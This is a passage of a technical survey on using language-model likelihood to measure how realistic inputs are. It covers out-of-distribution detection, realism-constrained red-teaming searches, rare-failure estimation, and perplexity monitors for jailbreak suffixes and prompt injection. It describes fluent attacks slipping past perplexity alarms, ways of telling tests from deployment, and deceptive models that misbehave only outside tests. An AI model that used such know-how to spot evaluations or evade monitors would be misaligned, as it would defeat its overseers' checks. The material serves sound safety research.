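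Kamkari and colleagues' detector accepts an image only if the model gives it a high likelihood and also allows variation in many directions around it. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, adding the second condition raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for house numbers and from 0.391 to 0.655 for faces. Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the model puts very little total probability on these unfamiliar images. But they doubt that poor fit explains the high likelihoods, because flows can give their own samples lower likelihoods than unfamiliar images. Without the second condition, diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, had the same problem with house numbers.

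This dispute hasn't been settled. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists typicality, estimation error and the dominance of low-level features as competing explanations. They are partly compatible, since a preference for local features could cause the estimation error, and that error could harm detection most in regions with little probability mass. They differ most over whether the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, which is hard to determine for images of horses and house numbers.

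Exam questions turn up in both real chat traffic and test suites, so the two distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues show that when distributions overlap, no detector can avoid all errors, even one that uses the true distribution of the familiar data. They also show that a less accurate model can score higher than the true distribution. In one experiment they treated a trained flow model as the truth, trained a second flow on 40,000 of its samples, and used each to tell those samples from celebrity faces. The true distribution scored an AUROC of 0.96 and the second model scored 0.98, because the second model's errors happened to affect the faces more than the samples.

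They also prove, more generally, that for any score computed from a single input, there is some unfamiliar distribution that the score detects no better than chance. For likelihood, one such distribution contains only a few messages picked from many equally probable ones. Roger's log with specially chosen timestamps fits this description. A researcher therefore has to say which unrealistic inputs a score should catch before anyone can judge how good it is.

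### The same data in different units

Even without estimation error, density can be a poor guide to what is unusual. Suppose a service's response times are spread evenly between 1 and 10 seconds. The density is the same everywhere, so no response time looks stranger than another. An engineer who records responses per second instead has the same information, but a 10-second response now has 100 times the density of a 1-second response. The long times are squeezed into a small part of the new scale, which raises their density. If f converts the old measurement into the new one, then

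new density at f(x) = old density at x / |f′(x)|

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general argument on this formula. They argue that converting data into another form without losing information shouldn't change whether something is an anomaly, because that is a fact about the thing itself. But they prove that a suitable conversion can give the points almost any densities one chooses. In two or more dimensions, a conversion can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they also rely on density. An image file is already the product of many such conversions, made by the lens, the sensor and the software that shrank the picture.

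This proof does not apply to text, because messages have probabilities, not densities. Text has no equivalent of f′(x), so if 1 message in 1,000 is "hello", its probability stays 1 in 1,000 under any encoding that keeps different messages distinct, such as giving each one a serial number.

The choice of which inputs to count as the same does carry over to text. Suppose 1% of messages ask for a cover letter, in 10,000 equally common wordings, while 0.01% are copies of a single template that a program sends. The template is 100 times as probable as any one wording of the cover-letter request, but cover-letter requests as a group are 100 times as common as the template. Le Lan and Dinh mention tokenisation, reducing words to their dictionary forms and the choice of language as examples of such choices. A language model's p(x) is the probability of one exact text, so any change to the text counts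 as a new input. This is the strictest possible choice, and people rarely mean it when they ask whether a request is realistic.

### Style and meaning in text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes a background shift, where the setting or style changes, from a semantic shift, where the category of content is new. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because the words for praise stay much the same while the surrounding vocabulary changes. A classifier of news topics faces a semantic shift when it receives a new topic. Likelihood under a language model was better at detecting background shifts, while the confidence of a trained classifier was better at detecting semantic shifts.

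This fits the image results. Style affects almost every token, so small changes in surprisal per token quickly add up, whereas a change of meaning may depend on a few words. A realism score based on likelihood can therefore react strongly to harmless changes of style, such as when a service gains users who write in dialect or dictate their messages. It can also miss a test scenario that is written in fluent, ordinary English but has unrealistic content, such as an email assistant being given a set of documents that no company would give it.

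More recent results also vary with the kind of text. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a broad corpus called the Pile, on five kinds of text that the paper treated as unfamiliar. The table compares the AUROC of perplexity with that of the paper's method, which uses attention to pool information from across the text.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
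| Twitter | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Covid | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clinical | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4chan | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Reports | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Overall, perplexity beat three other established methods, whose averages were between 0.65 and 0.69. It detected tweets almost perfectly but was slightly worse than guessing on reports, probably because reports are written in predictable prose. Detection was also harder in practice than these averages imply, because with the threshold set for 95% true positives, the false positive rate averaged 59% for perplexity and 56% for *AP-OOD*.

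A larger model might do better on reports, but there is reason to doubt that scale solves the general problem. Suppose a model perfectly matches a corpus in which one document in a million is of kind Q. The model then assigns any text x of that kind a probability of at least q(x) divided by a million, where q(x) is the text's probability within Q. The average penalty for unfamiliarity, D(Q ‖ p), therefore can't exceed log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits for the *whole text*. The rest of the average surprisal, often hundreds of bits, is the entropy of Q. So as models learn to predict every kind of text well, their surprisal depends more on how complex a text is and less on how rare its kind is.

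Perplexity can still indicate how well a model's pretraining corpus covers a text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) studied what happens to a model's internal signs of truth when statements are reworded in unfamiliar ways, and used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar they were. The paper checked this measure on OLMo, a family of models with public training data. A statement's perplexity was highly correlated with how often its word sequences occur in the pretraining corpus, and using those counts instead of perplexity led to the same conclusions. However, how well the corpus covers a text can differ greatly from how often users send it, as the earlier comparison of corpora and traffic showed.

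### Dividing by a second model

Many of these failures occur because most of an input's surprisal comes from things unrelated to the question. A likelihood ratio, written here as a difference of logarithms, can cancel much of that unrelated surprisal.

score(x) = log₂ p₁(x) − log₂ p₂(x)

*Likelihood ratios for out-of-distribution detection* (Ren et al., 2019) introduced this method for out-of-distribution detection. The paper divides an input into the content that matters and a background, such as the black area around a handwritten digit. If the two parts are independent, the probability of the input is the product of their probabilities.

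p(x) = p × p(content)

According to Serrà and colleagues, the second model learns from randomly altered copies of the training images. The alterations are meant to destroy the content and leave the background statistics intact. If both models give the background the same probability, that probability cancels, and the score depends only on the content. The complexity correction works the same way, with the compressor as the second model, because a file compressed to L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ.

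Kamkari and colleagues compared these methods using the same flow for each. The figures are AUROCs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 |

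The ratio greatly improved the clothing model's detection of digits, but the CIFAR-10 model's detection of house numbers was still worse than guessing. In the last two rows, where likelihood alone worked well, both repairs made detection worse. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that researchers had fitted these methods to the famous failures, since papers often left out the easy cases.

The weakness is the choice of second model. Zhang and colleagues point out that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio is the best possible test when its denominator is the distribution the unfamiliar inputs come from. Randomly altered photographs of animals are a poor approximation of house numbers. The first table in this section suggests how much a better approximation would help. House numbers average 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under a model trained on house numbers,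 so a ratio of these two models would favour the correct source by about 1,020 bits per image. Likelihood alone was wrong by 3,300 bits in the other direction on the same images.

For chat messages, the corresponding ratio is p(x | D) / p(x | T), which we already needed in Bayes' rule to work out whether an input comes from deployment or a test. In the server log from the discussion of incidental detail, the ten timestamps contribute 264 bits of surprisal under a model of real logs. If a model of test logs also treats every time as equally likely, it assigns them the same 264 bits, and they cancel. If the remaining text has 280 bits under the model of real logs and 300 under the model of test logs, the 20-bit difference makes the ratio about a million to one in favour of a real log, regardless of what the times are.

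The ratio also moves in the right direction when an evaluator deletes the times from a log. Likelihood alone strongly favoured the stripped log, even though only one real log in a thousand lacks times. If half of all test logs lack them, deleting the times moves the ratio about 10 bits towards a test. A detail cancels out of the ratio only if it is equally probable under both models. If people who write tests tend to use round times such as 09:00:00.000, these won't cancel, because they are more probable under the test model than under the deployment model.

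Errors can cancel as well. If two models built in the same way both overestimate the surprisal of long messages, subtracting one from the other removes most of the mistake. This is one attraction of comparing a fine-tuned language model with the base model it came from. *Trust The Typical* is among the papers that cite this line of work, in the form of a paper titled *Your finetuned large language model is already a powerful out-of-distribution detector*. The score is

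log₂ p(x) under the fine-tuned model − log₂ p(x) under its base model

It is high for text that fine-tuning made more probable, and developers often have both models already.

UserLM-8b, the model trained to write users' messages, gives a typical 50-token PRISM message about 130 bits less surprisal than the 8B base model does. A likelihood ratio that large is strong evidence that the message resembles a user's turn in a chat more than it resembles general web text, though some of the difference may arise because the base model had little training on the chat format. A test prompt is also written as a user's turn, so its surprisal might fall just as much. To separate tests from real use, the second model has to be trained on test prompts, ideally with the same starting point and template as the first. A classifier trained on both test and real transcripts estimates the same ratio without modelling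 either kind of text in full.

Detectors of AI-written text that rely on perplexity alone tend to flag formal human prose as machine-written, because it is predictable. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) corrected for this by adding a denominator to the score, computed with a second model, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on a broad collection of human writing. The AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.992 when the human texts came from the *New York Times*, and from 0.805 to 0.907 on another collection. However, the paper reports that the correction made the detector somewhat worse at detecting text from other generators. A realism score fitted to last year's test suites could similarly be worse at recognizing test prompts from a new auditor.

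## Using likelihood to keep searches for model failures realistic

The detectors described so far scored images and texts that nobody had chosen with the score in mind. But a researcher searching for failures wants an input that makes a model misbehave and that an ordinary user might send, and the search may test thousands or millions of candidates against their measure of realism.

Roger describes two current ways to search for model failures. One allows any input. It is very good at finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do things its developers trained it never to do, but he considers it basically useless for learning how a model fails with benign users. The other keeps to natural-looking situations, but people rely on their own judgement of what is natural, so they can't compare two methods fairly or settle whether an example is cherry-picked. A numerical measure of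 realism would give them a common standard, and the likelihood a language model assigns to an input is an obvious candidate.

### Descriptions weighted by probability

The idea of using a model's estimate of realism in a search goes back to relaxed adversarial training, which the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger developed in 2019. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and training penalises that behaviour. This fails if the adversary can't produce the input. For example, a model could misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The adversary can't produce these factors, even though the model could check them with one multiplication.

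Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe an input without producing it, for example as "any message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". But the adversary could cheat by describing "any message that makes this model do harm". To prevent this, Christiano wanted to restrict which descriptions count, and Hubinger proposed weighting each description by how likely a matching input is to occur.

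probability of unacceptable behaviour ≈ P(a deployment input fits the description) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that it fits)

If a description fits one input in 10,000 and the model misbehaves on 1% of those, the description accounts for one failure per million inputs. With the cheating description, the model misbehaves on every input that fits, but the fraction of inputs that fit is then just the model's overall failure rate, so the adversary gains nothing.

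Both estimates come from a strengthened version of the model in training. Hubinger acknowledged that this stronger version would need a good model of the deployment distribution, which seemed hard to get. He also worried that knowing how deployment differs from training could help a deceptive model choose when to misbehave. He thought rough estimates would be good enough for most descriptions, as long as they weren't so uncertain that no model could ever be judged safe.

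This scheme assigns a probability to a whole class of inputs. Many later searches instead used the probability of a single string, which a language model computes directly.

### A likelihood term in the objective

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) search over pairs of a short prompt and a reply. Their objective scores each pair for the behaviour of interest, such as a harmless prompt followed by an insult. The reply must be the one the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. The prompts they found were often unnatural or gibberish, so they added the prompt's average log-probability per token to the objective.

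fluency(x) = [ log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁) ] / (m − 1)

They tried several weights for this term, from 0 to 1, and sometimes also held the opening words fixed. Their published examples vary in realism. "Florida governor", which GPT-2 completed with the name of a former governor, could pass for a search query, but "Russia USPS chairman" could not.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an investigator model to write prompts that make a target model give a chosen reply y. Their objective has three terms.

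objective = average log p(y | x) + β₁ × (entropy of the investigator's prompts) − β₂ × (average surprisal of the prompts under the target)

The entropy term rewards variety, because the investigator otherwise tends to settle on asking the target to repeat the reply. The surprisal term discourages gibberish, which Li and colleagues say developers can easily detect and defend against. They do not present the term as a measure of how often users send a prompt.

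With both weights set to 1, however, the objective does say something about frequency. The best possible investigator then writes prompts in proportion to p(x) × p(y | x), where p(x) is the target's own input likelihood. The objective also can't exceed

log [ sum over all x of p(x) × p(y | x) ]

which is the log of the probability that the target gives reply y to a prompt drawn from p(x). The search therefore puts a lower limit on the rate of the bad reply, provided that p(x) is the right distribution of prompts.

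Other weights break this connection. Suppose prompt A has 40 bits of surprisal and produces the bad reply with probability 2⁻¹⁰, while prompt B has 60 bits and always produces it. With β₂ at 1, A totals 50 bits and B totals 60, so the search ranks A first, since its total is lower. If prompts arrived with probability p(x), the failure would reach users through A 1,024 times as often as through B. With β₂ at 0.1, A totals 14 bits and B only 6, so the search ranks B first.

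Even the correct weight depends on the target model's p(x), and the main target here was Llama 3.1 8B. A closely related chat model was about 72 bits worse than UserLM-8b at predicting a typical PRISM message. If the errors in p(x) differ between prompts by even a third of that, about 24 bits, they can reverse the order of A and B.

### What the search does to the measure

A search also makes the likelihoods of the prompts it returns less trustworthy. If f(x) is the true frequency of an input and e(x) is the model's error in bits, then

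log₂ p(x) = log₂ f(x) + e(x)

Suppose a search finds 1,000 failing prompts that are all equally common in reality, and the model's errors in log-probability are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 bits. The prompt with the highest likelihood will have an error of about +32 bits on average, which means the model overestimates its frequency by a factor of several billion. With a million prompts, the expected error of the highest-likelihood prompt rises to about +49 bits.

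This example is deliberately harsh, because the prompts differ only in their errors. If their true log-frequencies also vary, with a standard deviation of 30 bits, most of the winner's lead is real. The winner's expected error among 1,000 prompts then falls to about 10 bits, which still overstates its probability by a factor of about a thousand. Likelihood is therefore more reliable when a search chooses among very different prompts than when it generates many small variations on one prompt. It can fairly compare two drafts of a scenario that a person simply wrote, but a search through a thousand machine-made variants of one draft may keep the one that the model overrates most.

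The errors are also systematic. LeBrun and colleagues' models assigned too much probability to damaged sentences and random strings, and a search that swaps individual tokens produces many of both. Jones and colleagues saw a search exploit a different measure. When they included a neural toxicity classifier in their objective, the search found text that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they wanted, so they switched to a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

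Restricting the search to plausible tokens helps only partly. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) tested two methods that build on text from a language model's predictions. The methods produced prompts that were closer to natural language than those from other token-level searches, but still visibly different from what users write.

Researchers can guard against this by scoring the winning prompts with a model that wasn't used in the search. Jones and colleagues did this with a larger model, GPT-3's davinci-002, and also read the prompts. Prompts from a search against the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J had an average log-perplexity 0.6 to 5 points lower than those from a search against GPT-2, even without the fluency term. But scoring with a second model can't reveal errors that both models share, and models trained on similar text probably share many.

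### Adding up every failing input

Even an exact likelihood for the failing prompt a search finds isn't enough to work out how likely the model is to fail overall. In Roger's AdvBench example, a failing prompt with a probability of 2⁻³⁰ could be the only one or one of many. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), therefore tries to estimate the total probability of all failing inputs.

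P(failure) = sum over all x of D(x) × C(M(x))

This resembles the opening section's formula for the rate of bad behaviour, but here D(x) is the probability of input x under whatever distribution the evaluator chooses. The model's output, M(x), is fixed for each input, so C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A search that returns one prompt has found one term of this sum.

The terms for similar prompts can differ greatly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewrites of a query, not meant to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They call the estimate for a single query a poor proxy for behaviour in deployment. A single reply per query is also too few. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once with its most probable tokens, it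 gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. So for models that sample their replies, C has to become a probability too.

ARC tested ways of estimating the sum on small language models with one, two or four layers. A "failure" meant that the model output one particular next token, which had a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these failures even once.

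Importance sampling gets around this by drawing inputs from another distribution, Q, under which failures are more common, and weighting each failure by D(x)/Q(x). If a tenth of Q's samples fail and each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵, the estimated failure rate is one in a million. The weights correct for oversampling failures, so the evaluator can search for them deliberately and still estimate how common they are under D.

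But this requires an exact value of D(x) for every sampled input, and any error carries over into the estimate. ARC knew these values because it defined the distributions itself, drawing each token independently. A typical input from its "English" distribution is a random series of words that no user would send. ARC suggests using the output of a generative model as D in future work, which would raise the question again of whether that model matches real use.

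Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often finds no failing input and returns an estimate of zero. Their method and two of ARC's instead fit a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, then use it to estimate how often an extreme activation would cause a failure. In ARC's tests, its two methods were less accurate than importance sampling, but they don't require finding a failing input. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores this type of approach partly because adversarial training might miss the failures of a deceptive model. Such methods could in principle help with the RSA-2048 case, but they still rely on activations from inputs drawn from D.

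ARC also proposes a use for D that doesn't require it to be realistic. To check a model that might behave well only in training, an evaluator could choose a D broad enough to give some probability to any input that might arrive in deployment. If D gives every real input at least 1/K of its true frequency, the failure rate in deployment is at most K times the rate under D. For example, if K is 1,000, a failure rate of one in a billion under D guarantees a rate of at most one in a million in deployment.

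Language models are poorly suited to giving such guarantees, because small errors in each token's probability can compound until a long message looks a million times rarer than it is. If K is a million, the same failure rate of one in a billion guarantees only that deployment has at most one failure per thousand inputs.

### Forecasts from a sample of queries

A developer who can sample queries doesn't have to calculate their probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows a given behaviour. It then predicts the highest such probability in a much larger sample of queries.

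Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory supports the assumption that −log Q(n) follows a power law for large n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and should fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n. One query in 10,000 should therefore exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

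The method fits this relationship to the ten highest values in the evaluation set. In tests with requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

All of this assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments guaranteed this, because the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each substance and then split them into "evaluation" and "deployment" sets. They tested changes in the number of queries but not in the kind. For real use, they suggest taking evaluation queries from past traffic or a small beta test, but note that users may find new uses for a model and that adversaries adapt.

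The curve could fit well even if Claude's queries don't match those of real users. If real users send the riskiest kinds of query ten times as often as Claude wrote them, failures that the curve predicts for 100,000 queries would tend to occur within the first 10,000.

The paper favours forecasting over optimisation partly because an optimiser can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. A forecast avoids the first problem if its queries are representative, but a sample of model-written queries can still leave out a situation that real users often create.

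### RareTrap and its surrogate

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that combines a deliberate search with a known distribution of prompts. It uses a second language model, the surrogate, to define that distribution. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. RareTrap draws a random point in a 200-dimensional space, converts it into 40 positions in the surrogate's embedding space, and forms a prompt from the token nearest to each position.

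This method does not use the surrogate's next-token probabilities, so nothing encourages the tokens to form a sentence. The prompts are odd enough that a provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them before they reached Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The search keeps the 10% of prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, generates variations on them, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. With OLMo 3 7B, 38.5% of the prompts after two rounds produced a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of such a reply was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.385%. The estimates agreed closely with plain sampling in the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared the two.

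However, the estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. The table shows the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens with two surrogates: the target itself and Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model.

| Target | Target as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
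| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The estimate changes almost 60-fold for Nemotron and moves in the opposite direction for Mistral and OLMo. The estimate for Qwen3-14B, which shares a vocabulary with Qwen3-0.6B, hardly changes in this test, but its estimates for extreme repetition differ by a factor of about 15. Eshra and colleagues say that readers should treat the figures as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

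They argue that a fixed surrogate still allows a fair comparison between models. Their results offer a little support for this. Qwen3.8-27B produced overlong replies more often than Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with each of two outside surrogates, but the difference was a factor of 55 with one and 13 with the other. They also argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under *every* such distribution. That is a reasonable standard for robustness, even though it doesn't require the prompts to be realistic, and a developer who pays for 20,000 wasted tokens has reason to care about strange prompts.

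### A probable reply to an artificial scenario

BLOOM-WILT applies the target model's probabilities to that model's replies. It extends Bloom, an open-source tool in which an auditor invents scenarios, plays the user and scores how strongly the target shows a given behaviour. Skapars and Manino steer the target's replies towards the behaviour while checking that they remain probable under the unsteered target. This check is meant to exclude replies that the model would almost never produce by itself.

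In tests of whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, the best of several unsteered conversations per scenario scored 51% on average for the behaviour, while steered conversations averaged 100%. Steering also made the replies more probable. The geometric mean of their token probabilities rose from 27.5% to 40%, so surprisal fell from 1.86 to 1.32 bits per token.

These probabilities, p(y | x), are conditional on the scenario x. To turn them into a failure rate in deployment, an evaluator would also need to know how often x occurs, which the experiment doesn't measure. Skapars and Manino acknowledge that the scenarios "can be artificial" and that a capable target may recognise the test and behave differently. They suggest giving the auditor real user inputs to start from and extending the conversations to ten or more turns.

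A behaviour can also be rare within a scenario even when the reply's tokens are probable. In a simpler test on the same model and behaviour, with one reply per scenario, Skapars and Manino had to take the best of 898 unsteered replies to match the score of one steered reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number of unsteered replies needed ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. A harmful reply can be more probable than most individual replies and still belong to a rare group, like the all-heads run in the coin example.

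### Limiting the search to a number of seeds

Roger's proposal starts with a simulator, a model trained to imitate the inputs of benign users. A number called a random seed fixes all of the simulator's random choices, so a given seed always produces the same input. If a service will receive n inputs, the search may use only seeds 1 to n.

If the simulator matches real use, these n inputs are another sample from the deployment distribution, so a search through all of them is as likely to find a failure as deployment is to produce one. With a million inputs and a failure rate of one in a million, both chances are 63%. If the only failing input is one string with probability 2⁻³⁰, both are about 0.1%. A more thorough search can't raise either figure. The seed also determines every timestamp in a simulated server log, so nobody can choose them.

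Generating and testing a million inputs takes a lot of computation, so Roger suggests splitting the seed. The first half of an input could come from one of 1,000 seeds and the second half from one of another 1,000, which still gives a million combinations. People or models can choose a promising first half and then test only its 1,000 continuations. A more general version lets the searcher change seeds at several chosen points in the text while accounting for how much freedom this adds.

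The split version isn't quite equivalent to a million separate inputs. Suppose a failure depends only on a first half that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. A million real inputs would contain about ten such first halves, but a sample of 1,000 first halves has only a 1% chance of including one. The expected number of failures is the same, because every continuation of that first half would fail, but the search will usually find none.

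A larger difficulty is that Roger assumes the simulator captures the input distribution perfectly, which he calls somewhat unrealistic but probably fine. When failures are rare, though, even small inaccuracies matter. Suppose one simulated input in 10,000 is garbled in a way that real inputs never are, and the target fails on 1% of the garbled ones. A million seeds would produce one such failure on average, as many as a real failure rate of one in a million would. UserLM-8b and similar models that imitate users are almost certainly less accurate than that. A simulator can also miss real failures, for example if it was trained on chats and the target works mainly with company files.

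Restricting the search to n seeds does limit the effect of these errors. The search can then find only what the simulator produces in n attempts, so garbled text that appears once in a billion samples is very unlikely to come up in a million. A search by likelihood can find any string that the model overrates, even one it would almost never generate. Roger would also welcome a contest to find failing inputs with low perplexity, but he considers that measure less principled.

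### Searching for kinds of query

Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming, from 2026, searches over categories of queries rather than individual strings. A category might be "questions in Portuguese about a family dispute". These categories are similar to the descriptions in relaxed adversarial training, and the same two factors apply: how often an input fits the category, and how often the model fails on inputs that fit.

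A category is more practical to work with than a string because a developer with access to logs can count how often the category occurs, while most long strings will never recur. Suppose a category accounts for one message in 50,000, and the model fails on 10 of 500 sample queries from it. Failures from this category then occur in about one of every 2.5 million messages. To find 20 real examples of the category, the developer would have to classify about a million messages, which is feasible for a large service.

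Selection can mislead this search too, since a category may have the highest measured failure rate by chance. The evaluator can check by drawing 500 new queries from the category and measuring again. Repeating the measurement doesn't help when a model overestimates a string's likelihood, because the same model will give the string the same score every time.

If a model writes all the queries and tends to phrase them as tidy, complete requests, drawing a new sample won't correct that bias. Because ordinary rewording can matter a lot, the 2% failure rate in this example could be far from the rate for real Portuguese speakers asking about their families. To find out, the evaluator would have to test the model on messages those users actually sent.

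## Using low likelihood as an alarm on live traffic

Tests before release can't cover every kind of input, so operators also watch for strange ones as they arrive. A perplexity monitor raises an alarm when a language model assigns a message very low probability. The reasoning is that if ordinary messages are probable, an improbable one is presumably not ordinary. Live traffic is a good place to check this reasoning because every message in it came from deployment, including the ones that set off the alarm.

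### How the monitor works

The operator scores a sample of ordinary messages with a language model, picks a threshold that few of them exceed, and flags any new message that scores above it. The score is usually perplexity, which adjusts for length.

But averaging over a whole message can hide a strange passage. Suppose 380 tokens of a message have 3 bits of surprisal each, and another 20 tokens are gibberish with 14 bits each. The average is 3.55 bits, so the gibberish raises the message's perplexity only from 8 to about 12. Some monitors therefore score short windows of tokens and use the highest score. A 20-token window that covers the gibberish has a perplexity of about 16,000.

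Perplexity is especially good at detecting gibberish. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that it is the optimal statistic for deciding whether a text came from the scoring model or from tokens drawn uniformly at random. This is because it amounts to a likelihood ratio. Under uniform drawing from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, every token has a surprisal of about 17 bits, so for texts of a given length the ratio depends only on the surprisal under the language model. In the paper's test, a small Llama model's perplexity separated WildChat queries almost perfectly from 128 machine-optimised strings.

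The threshold is only an estimate. If an operator uses the highest score among 100 ordinary messages, about 1% of later messages will exceed it on average, but there is a 5% chance that more than 3% will. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates detectors of malicious instructions hidden in the text that agents read. It picks thresholds for 1% false alarms on the same ordinary data it uses for the evaluation. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because in a real deployment the operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

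### Measured error rates

The first studies, in 2023, tested perplexity monitors on adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an optimiser adds to a harmful request to make a model comply. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 of these attacks and 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of those prompts were very short, whereas a suffix makes a prompt longer. A classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 working suffix attacks in the test set.

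In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. Almost no suffix attacks got past the filter, but it also flagged an average of 6.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval across five scoring models, with rates ranging from 2.7% to 11.1%. They concluded that rejecting about one in ten ordinary queries would be untenable, but that the filter could still help decide which prompts need further checks.

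Harmful inputs written in fluent language generally do not set off a perplexity alarm.

Later evaluations report fewer false alarms. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested a monitor on emails containing hidden instructions padded with random tokens. NVIDIA includes a perplexity alarm in its NeMo Guardrails software and gives the alarm's error rates in its *Jailbreak Protection* documentation. The table covers only attacks that contain gibberish.

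| Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | nearly all | 6.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, ten-token windows | all | 8.9% |
| *Lessons from Defending Gemini*, two Gemini models | 75% and 69% | 1% |
| NVIDIA, start and end of the prompt | 49 of 50 | 0.04% |

NVIDIA reports the best figures, but it set its threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, which guaranteed that it would catch 49 of them. It measured false alarms on its own collection of prompts and warns of "significantly more" on code and non-English text. The product also has an alarm for the opposite case, long text with unusually low perplexity. This alarm divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high results. At the default threshold, it catches 31% of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of other prompts.

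False-alarm rates are hard to compare because studies report them differently. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviewed six published defences and found usable false-alarm rates for only three, each measured under different conditions.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a harder test, which compares several kinds of attack with ordinary prompts of matching perplexity. By design, whole-prompt perplexity performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 across six models. Windowed perplexity reached 0.77 to 0.91 with the best window size for each model. The paper's own method keeps a running total that grows while the model remains more uncertain than usual about the next token, and it reached 0.82 to 0.91. This test is closer than the 2023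 tests to the problem facing an operator whose real traffic contains many high-perplexity messages.

### Ordinary messages that score high

Alon and Kamfonas found that the highest perplexity scores for ordinary prompts were among single words and short phrases, particularly ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, irregular symbols or languages other than English. Some one-word messages, such as "continue", "thanks" and "yes", had no valid score, presumably because perplexity needs at least one earlier token to predict from. These messages make sense in a conversation, so scoring them with the preceding turns would help.

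A single typing error in a short message can set off an alarm. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was 997, so the extra letter would have triggered an alarm. In a long message, one such error would make little difference to the average.

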